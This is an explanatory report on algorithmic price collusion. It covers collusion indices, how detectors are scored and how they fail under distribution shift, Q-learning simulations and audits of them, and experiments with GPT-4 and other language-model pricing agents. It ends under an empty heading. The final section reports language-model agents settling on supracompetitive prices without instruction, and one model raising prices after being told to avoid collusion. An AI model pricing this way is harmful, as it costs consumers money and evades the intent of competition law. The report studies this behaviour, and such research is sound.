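# Detecting algorithmic collusion, and whether detectors work in markets they were not built on

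## What counts as collusion when algorithms set the prices, and what does a detector look for?

Algorithmic collusion occurs when competing sellers use software to set their prices and the software settles on prices above the competitive level, although nobody programmed it to. Pricing software ranges from fixed rules, such as staying a cent below the cheapest rival, to learning programs that try out prices, record the profit and adjust. Such software is common. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) repeats an estimate that algorithms set the prices of roughly a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon by 2015.

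When learning programs set prices, investigators can examine the prices and the code, but they don't have the e-mails, meetings and confessions that human cartels tend to leave. Competition authorities and researchers have built detectors, which are rules that take data about a market or an algorithm and return a verdict or a score for collusion. Most of these rules come from known cartels or simulated markets. Whether a detector works in other markets depends a good deal on how its builders defined collusion.

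### The pricing game

Economists study the problem with a repeated pricing game. In every period all sellers name a price at the same moment, customers buy, and everyone sees the prices before the next period begins. The standard version comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, who used it for experiments with Q-learning, a learning rule that keeps a table of estimated long-run payoffs for each action in each state and updates it by trial and error. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to supply. Seller $i$ sells

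$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

units and earns $(p_i - 1)q_i$. Economists call this logit demand. Here $a = 2$ is the quality of each product, $a_0 = 0$ is the appeal of buying neither, and $\mu = 0.25$ measures how different the two products are in customers' eyes. As $\mu$ falls toward zero they become perfect substitutes.

The competitive (Nash) price is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone in a one-period game. Setting the derivative of a seller's profit to zero, with the rival's price held fixed, gives $p_i - 1 = 0.25/(1 - q_i)$. Both sellers satisfy this condition at a price of about 1.473, where each sells 0.471 units and earns 0.223. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit. A single owner of both products loses nothing when a customer switches between them, so the condition becomes $p - 1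 = 0.25/(1 - 2q)$ and the price rises to about 1.925. Each product then earns 0.337. Prices above 1.473 are supracompetitive in this market. Because customers do not treat the products as identical, even the competitive price is 47 percent above cost, so a high margin alone is not evidence of collusion.

Both sellers would prefer a price of 1.925 to 1.473, but 1.925 is hard to sustain. If one seller stays there and the other cuts its price to about 1.66, the one that cuts earns a profit of 0.412 for that period, while its rival's profit falls to 0.201. In a one-period game both would cut, and the only equilibrium is for both to charge 1.473.

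Repetition changes this, because a seller can make tomorrow's price depend on what its rival does today. Suppose each seller charges 1.925 until somebody goes lower, then charges 1.473 forever. This rule is called a grim trigger. A seller that cuts its price gains 0.075 once and loses 0.114 in every later period. Let $\delta$ be the value today of one unit of profit next period. Staying at the high price is at least as profitable as cutting if $0.075 \le 0.114 \times \delta/(1-\delta)$, which holds for any $\delta$ above roughly 0.40, the threshold that Calvano and colleagues also report. Their simulations use $\delta = 0.95$, which is high enough for a much milder threat to work. Charging 1.473 for one period and then returning to 1.925 is enough once $\delta$ passes about 0.65.

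In this report, enforcement means a response by rivals that makes cutting the price unprofitable. When each seller expects enforcement and the high price holds without any agreement, economists call it tacit collusion. In theory, sellers won't necessarily reach this outcome. The folk theorem, a standard result on repeated games, shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including charging 1.473 forever.

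A seller that answers a rival's price cut with its own may be carrying out a threat or just competing. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, separates punishment that costs the punisher money from punishment that does not. In the two-seller market, a firm whose rival has just moved to 1.66 would earn the most in that period by pricing at about 1.55, so a firm that does this is simply competing. A firm that goes well below 1.55 gives up profit now, which makes sense only as part of a longer plan. Dorner treats costly punishment as the stronger evidence of an attempt to collude, but grants that punishment without a cost can sometimes keep prices up too. Anyone who tests an algorithm by forcing a price cut and watching the reply has to tell the two apart.

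### How high is high?

Studies usually report a collusion index, which places an outcome between the competitive benchmark (0) and the monopoly benchmark (1). There are two versions, and they give different numbers for the same market:

$$\text{price index} = \frac{p - 1.473}{1.925 - 1.473} \qquad \text{profit index} = \frac{\pi - 0.223}{0.337 - 0.223}$$

When both sellers charge 1.70, each earns about 0.304, which gives a price index of 0.50 and a profit index of 0.71. The profit index is higher because profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and flattens out near the monopoly price, so the first half of the price rise brings well over half of the profit gain. A profit index of 0.7 therefore indicates a smaller price rise than a price index of 0.7.

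Lee (2026) points out in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that the profit index falls again when sellers raise prices above the monopoly level and customers stop buying, so the same value can correspond to two different prices. In the two-seller market, prices of 1.70 and 2.14 both yield a profit of 0.304. The price index separates the two cases (0.50 and 1.48), so Lee reports both indices.

Both versions of the index need benchmarks calculated for the specific market. Lee's market has the same costs and demand formula but four sellers, which makes the competitive price 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. A price of 1.473, the competitive price with two sellers, therefore has a price index of about 0.20 with four. A researcher can compute the benchmarks exactly in a simulation, but in a real market someone has to estimate demand and costs first, and any errors in those estimates directly affect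 the index.

### Three things called collusion

Suppose two shops have charged 1.70 for the same kind of kettle every week for a year. Several explanations fit this price record. The shops' pricing programs may never have tried a lower price. Each program may have learned from experience not to cut its price, because the other would respond by charging 1.473 for a while. Or the two managers may have agreed by e-mail to charge 1.70 and to retaliate if either cheated. Two other managers might have made the same agreement and then both broken it, so that their price is back at 1.473.

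| What happened | High-price outcome | Strategy that enforces it | Agreement in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither program tried a price below 1.70 | Yes | No | No |
| Each program punishes cuts; the firms had no contact | Yes | Yes | No |
| The managers agreed on 1.70 and back it with threats | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The managers agreed on 1.70, then both cheated | No | No | Yes |

Each column has defenders. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "collusion" to describe the outcome alone, citing the argument that consumers suffer from the prices and not from the policy function that produced them. That is clearly right about consumers, but high prices can have innocent causes. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2019) gives the example of a government price floor that makes prices supracompetitive without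 any collusion.

Harrington therefore defines collusion as the use of a strategy that rewards a rival for keeping to the high price and punishes it for departing. Calvano and colleagues take the same view. They argue that without enforcement, a high price may be a failure to optimise, and that firms would soon discard a program that failed grossly. This argument is weaker for small failures. A kettle seller at 1.70 whose rival never reacts could raise its profit from 0.304 to 0.321, less than 6 percent, by moving to about 1.57. A firm that does not know its demand curve could overlook that gain for a long time. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) uses the established term "spurious collusion" for high prices among Q-learning programs that have no memory and so cannot punish a rival.

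Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies, which American courts read as agreements to limit competition. Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements and "concerted practices". On Harrington's account of the law in 2019, US law permits high prices and even a reward-punishment strategy. The offence lies in how the firms arrived at that strategy, and courts nearly always want evidence that they communicated. Courts have a practical reason for this, since they cannot sensibly order a firm to set its prices without regard to how competitors will react. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) calls the focus on overt communication counterproductive where algorithms learn from the market itself, and its recommendations include statistical tests on data from deployed algorithms.

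A detector trained on cases labelled collusive or competitive learns whichever definition of collusion was used to label them. Records of prosecuted cartels use the legal definition and cover only agreements that somebody discovered. If the cases labelled competitive include sellers who punish price cuts without an agreement, the detector will learn to classify such sellers as competitive. Simulated cases can be labelled by outcome (whether a collusion index is above some cut-off) or by enforcement (whether deviating pays), and the two labels can disagree badly. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), the mean price index across 1,024 simulated pairs of Q-learning sellers was 0.668, yet in all but one pair at least one seller could have gained by deviating. Even the enforcement label depends on which deviations the researcher tries. *Convergence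 to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested one-period deviations with a different learning algorithm and found them unprofitable in 36 percent of simulations.

### How to score a detector

A simple detector needs only prices. Collusive prices tend to be steadier than competitive ones, because cartel members do not react to every change in cost. Harrington and Imhof (2022), in *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a cartel in frozen perch. The coefficient of variation of the price (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.022 in the cartel years and 0.095 afterwards, while the variation in cost changed far less. A statistic whose value tends to differ between collusion and competition is called a screen. An authority could flag every market where the coefficient falls below a threshold such as 0.058, halfway between the two values.

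A flag is only a reason to investigate, because investigators can rarely infer a firm's strategy from prices alone. In Harrington's example, one firm raises its price and another soon follows. Both may have faced the same cost increase, or the first may have been inviting its rival to collude and the rival accepted. An investigator cannot rerun human managers' decisions to find out which happened, but may be able to copy a pricing program and test how it responds.

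A detector makes a false positive when it flags a competitive case and a false negative when it passes a collusive one. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) applies these terms to audits of algorithms, where a false positive is a competitive algorithm that fails the audit and a false negative is an algorithm that enables supracompetitive prices but passes. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a perch-style screen, a higher threshold catches more cartels but also flags more competitive sellers.

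Accuracy is the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly. Harrington and Imhof report 84 percent accuracy for machine-learning screens on 584 Swiss construction tenders. Accuracy can mislead when collusion is rare. If only 2 percent of markets are collusive, a rule that never flags anything is 98 percent accurate.

Researchers often prefer a measure called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random collusive case above a random competitive one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If a detector gives three collusive markets scores of 9, 7 and 4 and two competitive markets scores of 6 and 2, the collusive market scores higher in five of the six possible collusive-competitive pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is convenient for comparing detectors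 but risky to rely on when putting one to use. If every score in a new country were 4 points higher, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but an authority that kept its old threshold of 5 would flag all five markets.

### When the market is not the one the detector came from

All these scores measure performance on a particular set of cases. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a detector was built on and the data it is used on. It takes three forms, which can occur together but need different remedies.

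A detector's inputs may take different values in a new market while their relationship to collusion stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, a detector might use the variation in prices and costs, but its builders might have had data only from markets with stable costs. An authority then applies it to a chemical whose input cost varies widely. Stable prices despite large cost swings are a warning sign of collusion, as Harrington and Imhof show for a urethane cartel, and this may be equally true in the old markets and the new one. But the builders' data included almost no such cases, so the detector's result for the chemical is an extrapolation.

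The share of collusive cases may differ between the markets a detector was built on and those where it is used, which statisticians call label shift. Suppose a detector misses 20 percent of collusive markets and wrongly flags 10 percent of competitive ones. Among 1,000 markets of which half are collusive, it raises 450 flags, and 400 are right. Among 1,000 online product markets of which 20 are collusive, it raises 114 flags, and only 16 are right. The error rates and the AUROC are the same in both cases. An authority that knew the true share could raise the detector's threshold accordingly, but Harrington and Imhof stress that nobody knows how many cartels go undiscovered.

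The most troublesome problem is concept shift, a change in the link between the signal and collusion. The perch screen flags steady prices, but Calvano and colleagues found that about 36 percent of their simulated markets ended in price cycles, with profits still far above the competitive level. Suppose both sellers in the standard market alternate between 1.60 and 1.85. Their average profit index is about 0.70, but the screen clears them because the coefficient of variation of their price is 0.072, on the competitive side of the 0.058 threshold. Checking whether the new data resemble the old would not expose the mistake, since 0.072 is an ordinary value in either market. Finding it requires cases from the new market that are already known to be collusive or competitive.

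## What do learning algorithms do in simulated markets, and is it collusion?

Most of the evidence that pricing programs can reach high prices on their own comes from simulations, which also supply many of the labelled cases researchers use to test detectors. Since Calvano and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2020, economists have argued about whether these high prices amount to collusion.

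### How a seller learns to price

The experiment places two Q-learning programs in the standard two-seller market, where the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. Each program can charge one of 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Each program's memory holds only the two prices from the last period. This pair is the state of the market, so there are 225 possible states. Each program keeps a table with one cell for each price in each state, or 3,375 cells in total. The cell $Q(s,a)$ holds the program's current estimate of the total discounted profit from charging price $a$ in state $s$ and then, in each later period, charging the price with the highest estimate in the table for that period's state.

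At the start, each cell holds the profit that the price would earn against a rival choosing at random. In every period the program looks up the current state and charges the price with the highest number, except that with probability $\varepsilon$ it charges a random price instead. It then sees its profit $\pi$ and the new state $s'$, and updates the cell it has just used:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

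The learning rate $\alpha$, here 0.15, is the weight on new experience, and $\delta$ is 0.95.

Suppose both sellers have been charging 1.78. Each earns 0.322 per period, which is worth 6.45 in discounted terms if it continues forever. One program tries 1.66 and earns 0.350. Say its estimate for that price was 6.30, and the highest estimate in the new state is only 6.20 because the rival tends to follow a cut with low prices. The new estimate is 0.85 × 6.30 + 0.15 × (0.350 + 0.95 × 6.20) = 6.29, which is lower than before even though the cut raised profit in that period. If the rival ignored the cut, the new state would be worth about 6.45 and the term in parentheses would be 6.48, so the program would gradually learn that cutting beats staying. The program has no model of its rival, so anything it learns about retaliation is contained in these estimates.

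The probability that a program picks its price at random falls over time as $\varepsilon = e^{-\beta t}$, where $t$ counts the periods and $\beta$ is 0.000004. After 100,000 periods a program still picks at random two times in three, and after a million periods less than 2 percent of the time. Calvano and colleagues stop a run once neither program's preferred price in any state has changed for 100,000 periods. This takes at least hundreds of thousands of periods, which would be several years of trading even with a new price every few minutes.

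### A price war after every cut

Over 1,000 runs, the profit index averaged 0.85. It ranged from about 0.70 to 0.90 across different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With three sellers it fell to 0.64, and with four to 0.56. When demand varied randomly from period to period, the index stayed between 0.70 and 0.80. The biggest disruption came from a seller that entered and left the market at random, which brought the index below 0.60.

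Prices fell when retaliation could not deter the programs from cutting prices. With $\delta$ at 0.35, the profit index was 0.16, and the coarse price grid alone could account for 0.12 of that. Programs without memory also priced close to the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues infer that the high prices in the other simulations must come from something more sophisticated than bad learning.

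Calvano and colleagues' main evidence is a forced-deviation test on the frozen policies. They make one seller cut its price for a single period to the level that maximizes its profit in that period, then let both programs set prices as before. The rival cuts too, the first seller keeps its price low, and the two return to the old prices within about five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of runs, the cut lowered the first seller's discounted profit, typically by 3 to 4 percent. They read this as punishment followed by a return to cooperation. They also found that settings of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with harsher price wars tended to have higher profits.

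After a small price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further in the next period before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues also argue that this pattern points to punishment, because prices that were simply drifting back to their resting point wouldn't fall further first.

The punishment is mild, however. In runs that had settled at a price of 1.78, the rival answered a cut of any size by moving to about 1.54. If the first seller cut to 1.60 and stayed there, the rival's most profitable reply for that period would be about 1.53, so replying with 1.54 costs it practically nothing. After a small cut to 1.74, the best reply would be 1.59, and going down to 1.54 sacrifices less than 1 percent of the period's profit. Under Dorner's distinction between costly and costless punishment, this is weaker evidence of collusion.

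### Other algorithms and other markets

In some experiments the sellers take turns setting prices, so each price stands for two periods and the rival reacts to it. Klein (2021) found supracompetitive prices among Q-learners in this set-up too, though Lopes de Moraes and De Losso note that his results depend on how finely the price range is divided. Calvano and colleagues are wary of the set-up because pricing software can react quickly, and a commitment to hold a price may make coordination easier.

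A bandit algorithm is simpler than Q-learning. It keeps one running estimate for each price and does not use the rival's prices, so it has no means of punishing a rival. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) still got supracompetitive prices from bandits. According to the summary in *By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024), high prices appeared when the sales data were fairly clean and disappeared when the data were noisy.

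Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study how noise and exploration interact in this kind of market. Their sellers fit a straight line to their own past prices and sales, ignore the rival, and charge the price the line implies is best, with a small random change. In one of their examples, a seller's expected sales are 2.5 minus its own price plus 0.4 times the rival's price. With no costs, the competitive price is 1.56 and the price that maximises joint revenue is 2.08. If the two prices vary independently, each seller correctly learns that raising its price by 1 reduces its sales by 1, and both end up at 1.56. But if their prices rose and fell together one for one, each seller would see sales drop by only 0.6 for every increase of 1. Customers would look less sensitive to price than they are, and the fitted line would imply that 2.08 is the best price.

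Wu and Zeevi prove that when sellers' price experiments fade too quickly, chance determines where prices settle. Three of their runs used identical settings, yet one ended near the competitive price, one near the collusive price and one in between. When sellers keep experimenting at a steady rate, prices converge to the competitive level. A seller that includes its rival's price in its estimates earns more than one that doesn't, so Wu and Zeevi doubt that ignoring rivals' prices reliably leads to high prices.

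Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can apply what it learns in one state to similar states. Two popular versions are the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the same values as Q-learning, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the probability of each price directly. The results of Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that neural networks learn to collude less easily than tables, contrary to a common assumption. In the same market with the same number of prices, PPO sellers clustered tightly around the competitive price and DQN sellers stayed near it, while Q-learners' prices varied more and tended to be higher. High prices were even less likely when a DQN seller was paired with a PPO seller. Deng and colleagues ran the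 neural networks for 100,000 periods and the Q-learners for a million. They judged that prices had stabilised by then, but a slow rise later remains possible.

Deng and colleagues also gave two Q-learners different learning rates. The faster learner charged less and earned more, sometimes by a wide margin. A firm that tunes its software for profit would therefore have reason to move away from the equal settings that most of the collusive results depend on.

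Schlechtinger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about neural networks. They simulated three or five sellers using PPO or DQN, and average prices ended above even their monopoly benchmark of 1.50. Hiding the rivals' prices made little difference. Their competitive benchmark is 1.01 in every setting, one step above the unit cost of 1, which is right when all customers buy from the cheapest seller. In another of their settings, though, customers spread over all the sellers, with the cheaper ones getting a somewhat larger share. Under the paper's profit formula, three sellers who each maximise one-period profit would then charge about 1.60, so high prices in that setting may be plain competition. This objection doesn't apply to the runs in which all customers buy from the cheapest seller, where prices also ended above the benchmark but varied a good deal more.

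There is less evidence on sellers with limited stock. Deng and colleagues include a market in which total demand is 1 minus the price and each seller can serve at most 0.6 per period. The faster of two Q-learners again charged less and earned more, though the results were more erratic. But capacity renews every period, so sellers don't have to save stock for later, and customers the cheaper seller turns away do not go to the more expensive one. An airline selling a fixed number of seats before departure faces a different problem, because near the deadline few periods remain in which a rival could punish a price cut.

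### Genuine or spurious?

Some of these sellers cannot be enforcing anything, so the others may not be either. In *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?*, a short follow-up to their experiment, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call collusion genuine when enforcement keeps prices high, and spurious when sellers are just missing a chance to earn more. They accept that both occur and try to identify when each does.

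The clearest cases of spurious collusion come from Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022). Their Q-learners either had no memory or ignored future profits, yet still settled on prices far above cost. They suggest this happens because an ordinary Q-learner updates its estimate only for the price it charged and doesn't calculate what a lower price would have earned. When they gave sellers that ignored future profits enough information about demand to update their estimates for every price in every period, prices fell to the competitive level.

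Calvano and colleagues (2023) put more of the blame on how those programs explored. Asker's sellers made no random choices. They started with unrealistically high estimates for every price, so each price they tried earned less than estimated and they moved on to the next, until the estimates matched the profits they were getting. If a seller tries a low price while its rival's is even lower, it will estimate that price to be worthless and may never go back to it. To compare the two methods, Calvano and colleagues simulated two sellers of identical products with a unit cost of 1 and customers willing to pay up to 2. Without memory, random explorers ended at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while sellers with optimistic starting values stayed much higher. The same happened when sellers had a memory but hardly valued the future. Once random explorers valued the future enough,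 they earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profit and responded to forced price cuts with price wars.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) describe another way to get high prices without threats. They analyse a prisoner's dilemma in which two programs without memory each choose to cooperate (set a high price) or defect (set a low one). According to Calvano and colleagues (2023), each program updates its estimated value of defecting faster than its estimated value of cooperating. When defecting looks better, both programs defect, profits drop, and the estimate for defecting soon falls below the estimate for cooperating. Both then cooperate until defecting looks better again. This cycle can continue indefinitely, with the two estimates staying close together. More random exploration or a neutral starting point breaks the cycle, and both programs learn to defect.

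So far this supports the 2020 result, since those sellers explored at random, had a memory and cared about the future. Epivent and Lambin (2022) tested the same sellers in the same market. When they forced one seller to raise its price, the rival started the same price war as after a cut, which is odd for a rule that is supposed to deter undercutting. Calvano and colleagues (2023) admit this is puzzling, but reply that the collusion is still genuine because a grim trigger also punishes any departure from the agreed price, including a rise. Another of Epivent and Lambin's findings is harder to answer. When they moved the whole price grid below the competitive level, the sellers punished rises toward the competitive price, even though those rises would have left both sellers better off.

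Den Boer and colleagues criticize the forced-deviation test. They show that the whole pattern (the rival cuts its price, prices recover and the deviation loses money) can come from pairs of strategies that are not in equilibrium and contain no scheme of rewards and punishments. One forced cut tests only one deviation, and a proper test would have to consider all of them. Den Boer and colleagues did this for a game with two prices by listing every strategy. With 15 prices and 225 states, there are too many strategies to list, because 15²²⁵ is a number with 265 digits.

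### The 2026 audit

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested most of these objections on one set of sellers, their 1,024 pairs of Q-learners trained in the 2020 market. They froze the policies before measuring anything.

The original forced-deviation result held up. After one algorithm cut its price for one period, the rival lowered its own price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their old pattern in 1,006. The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92 percent. On average, it raised the deviating algorithm's profit by 0.035 immediately and reduced it by 0.208 later.

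The audit then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs of sellers, the rival cut its price from about 1.78 to about 1.51, and prices then came back in the same way. This confirms Epivent and Lambin's finding, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offer a mechanical reason for it. Once both policies are frozen, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair, so a researcher can draw a map, called a strategy graph, of where each of the 225 states ends up. In 914 of the pairs of sellers, all 225 states led to the same final price or price cycle, called an attractor, so prices in those markets return to it after any forced change.

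Calvano and colleagues had noticed this in 2020. In 92 percent of their runs, every state led back to the long-run prices, which they took as a sign that the programs had learned to resume cooperation after any disturbance. Both groups observed nearly the same fact, so we can't use it to tell which interpretation is right.

A comparison with random policies is more informative. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers and applied the same forced price cut to these untrained sellers.

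| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Forced cuts after which the old price returned | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average number of periods to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Average number of attractors | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of states leading to the main attractor | 99.3% | 77.5% |

Untrained sellers return to their old prices after a price cut seven times out of ten, so a test that checks only whether prices recover would flag most random policies as collusive. Training clearly has an effect, since trained pairs return faster, more reliably and usually to higher prices. This comparison is less directly relevant to the overshooting argument, which is about how far prices fall before they recover.

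In another test, each trained seller faced a rival scripted to play grim trigger, starting at a cooperative price. Within four periods, 77 percent of the sellers undercut the rival and lost its cooperation for good. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the sellers have no working model of an opponent. This seems right, but the test doesn't rule out that the sellers had learned to punish their own partners, because none of them had faced a grim trigger in training. Calvano and colleagues had already observed that grim-trigger strategies never survive the exploration phase, because an accidental price cut would trap both sellers in a price war.

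The strongest evidence in the audit comes from calculating each seller's most profitable deviation. This avoids the 265-digit problem because a seller facing a frozen rival has an ordinary planning problem with 225 states rather than a game, and dynamic programming solves it exactly. The best plan raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average and by 94 percent in the most extreme case. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already following their best plan.

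These figures are hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper, in which about half the runs reached an equilibrium along the path of play and sellers gave up only 0.2 percent of their profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the results differ because the two teams measured different things. As they read it, the 2020 calculation covers a single price change, made from a state that the sellers actually visit, after which the seller returns to its usual policy. The best plan may leave that path and keep deviating, so both results could be correct. The audit also trained sellers for a fixed 2 million periods instead of waiting for their policies to stabilize. When the auditors trained five more pairs to the original stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4 percent. Five pairs is a small sample, but 10.4 percent is far above 0.2 percent.

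The best plan requires complete knowledge of the rival's policy, so one can object that no real seller could find it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso concede that no learning program computes it. But Q-learning does converge to the best policy against a fixed environment if it explores enough. If one firm froze its program and the other kept experimenting for long enough, the second firm should eventually learn to exploit the first. On this view, prices stay high in the simulations because both programs stop exploring at about the same time, before either learns to exploit the other.

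The auditors support this explanation by dividing the same price range into more steps while keeping the training time fixed. The average price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200. They attribute the drop to thinner exploration weakening coordination, but it may reflect a more basic failure to learn. With 200 prices, the table has 8 million cells, and a program that updates one cell per period for 2 million periods leaves at least three quarters of them untouched. If the tables start as they did in 2020, a seller that simply picks the best price against a random rival would charge about 1.58, which gives a price index of 0.23 to 0.24. Nearly every pair on the finest grids ended up at about that level. By contrast, Calvano and colleagues trained sellers with 100 prices until their policies were stable and found a profit index of 0.70.

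### Sellers that meet a stranger

A program that has learned a collusive strategy should be able to use it against another program that has also learned one. Rematching tests this by pairing sellers from separate training runs. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) argue in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* that rematching is also closer to practice than the usual experiment, because firms train their software privately before using it against competitors.

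| | Index | Learning after rematching | With own partner | With a stranger | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Profit | On | 0.85 | About 0.20 | Recovers to somewhat below 0.85 |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues | Profit | Off | 0.70 to 0.87 | About 0 | No recovery |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues | Profit | On | 0.70 to 0.87 | Above 0 | Recovers to a fairly high level |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Price | Off | 0.67 | 0.13 | Policies stay frozen |

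The first and last rows are more consistent than they look, because if both sellers charged the same price, at a price index of 0.13, their profit index would be about 0.22.

Learning the same price isn't enough for newly matched sellers to keep prices high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rematched sellers whose original pairs had settled on the same price, and the index still fell to 0.14. Eschenbaum and colleagues found out why by comparing pairs that had reached identical high prices. The pairs reacted quite differently to a forced price cut, and when one seller from each pair met in a new market, their reactions were incompatible. When the new rival also had different costs from the one the seller had trained with, the profit index fell by 72 percent on average.

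How reassuring this is depends on whether firms leave the learning switched on. With frozen policies, newly matched sellers price close to the competitive level and stay there. With learning on, the rematched sellers in Calvano and colleagues' simulations settled down again in less than a tenth of the original training time, even without random exploration. That is still tens of thousands of periods. At one price every five minutes, 30,000 periods would take about three and a half months, which is slow for a firm that loses money in the meantime, but possible.

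Eschenbaum and colleagues did find one kind of seller whose high prices survived rematching. When each program could see its own last price but not its rival's, sellers in markets with higher costs learned to price well above the competitive level and kept doing so with new partners. Eschenbaum and colleagues call this robust collusion and warn that firms could bring it about by agreeing on the design of their software. But under Harrington's definition these sellers aren't colluding, because a frozen program that cannot see its rival's price cannot punish a price cut.

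## Do language-model agents collude, and does their reasoning show it?

Q-learning programs need hundreds of thousands of periods to reach high prices, so a real shop is unlikely to use them. A large language model such as GPT-4 needs no practice in the market because it has already learned from a large amount of text, and a firm can set it up with a paragraph of instructions. It can also write out its reasoning before it sets a price, so investigators can examine that reasoning as well as the prices.

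### GPT-4 runs both shops

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in the standard two-seller market for 300 periods. In each period, each seller's model received its goal, its unit cost, a price ceiling, and a record of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit over the last 100 periods. Because a language model keeps no memory between calls, each model also wrote plans and insights that it received in the next period. The models were not given the demand formula and could not exchange messages.

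Fish and colleagues tested two prompts that told the agents to seek the highest long-run profit and mentioned neither collusion nor retaliation. P1 ended with a reminder that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and included the point that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each prompt 21 times.

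Over the last 50 periods, P2 sellers charged 1.689 on average, a price index of 0.48. P1 sellers charged a good deal more, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.925, and their joint profits came close to the monopoly level. When asked, P1 sellers consistently agreed that a lower price sells more, so ignorance of this doesn't explain their high prices. Prices stayed above the competitive level when demand varied at random and when one product was better than the other. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, a model two years newer, and got an average price of 1.79, a price index of 0.70.

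In another test, P2 also stated that profit now is better than profit later. The average price was 1.685, practically the same as before. This counts slightly against an explanation based on punishment, because a seller that cares less about the future has less to fear from punishment and should charge less. But the instruction gave no discount rate, and a mild preference for early profit needn't change prices.

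The results depend on the model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. P1 again led to higher prices than P2, but only 76 percent of P1 runs ended above the competitive price, and the average P2 price was below it.

In *Position*, Riemer and colleagues (2026) told a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 to maximise profit, and it charged 1.669 on average. When they also told it to avoid collusion, its average price rose to 1.900 while its profit index fell from 0.44 to 0.19. Two sellers who both held a price of 1.90 would have a profit index of about 0.99, so the prices behind that average must have varied widely. Riemer and colleagues conclude that the extra instruction made the model less rational, and report that such instructions worked better with GPT-5.4. A detector that used only the average price would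 give these sellers a price index of 0.94, despite their profit index of 0.19.

### Is anyone afraid of a price war?

Fish and colleagues looked for punishment in the models' writing and price movements. Of the 88,419 sentences in the plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers reset finished runs to an early period, replaced one seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. Its price was 0.039 higher on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. The procedure also erased the seller's insights in both experiments, but that alone can't explain effects in opposite directions.

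This is good evidence that the written plans influence the price. It doesn't show that a price war would have followed a cut, because that depends on the other seller. For this, Fish and colleagues estimated how a seller's price depends on both prices in the previous period:

$$p_{i,t} = \text{constant} + \gamma\, p_{i,t-1} + \delta\, p_{j,t-1}$$

In P1 runs, $\gamma$ was 0.484 and $\delta$ was 0.103, compared with 0.280 and 0.022 in P2 runs. Fish and colleagues interpret the positive $\delta$ as a sign of reward and punishment, and the positive $\gamma$ as a sign that both fade gradually.

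A positive $\delta$ is very weak evidence of punishment, because a competitive seller also lowers its price when its rival does. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that a seller in this market that maximises only its current profit lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit its rival cuts. The P1 sellers lowered theirs by 0.103, and even if the rival's cut had lasted, the effect would have built up to only about 0.20. Tran and Yu also ran the regression on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, after telling it to care only about the current period. Its $\delta$ was 0.21, although that instruction gave it no reason to punish anyone. Garra found the order of the two prompts reversed, with a $\delta$ of 0.077 for P1 and 0.165 for the lower-priced P2.

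### Different models and more sellers

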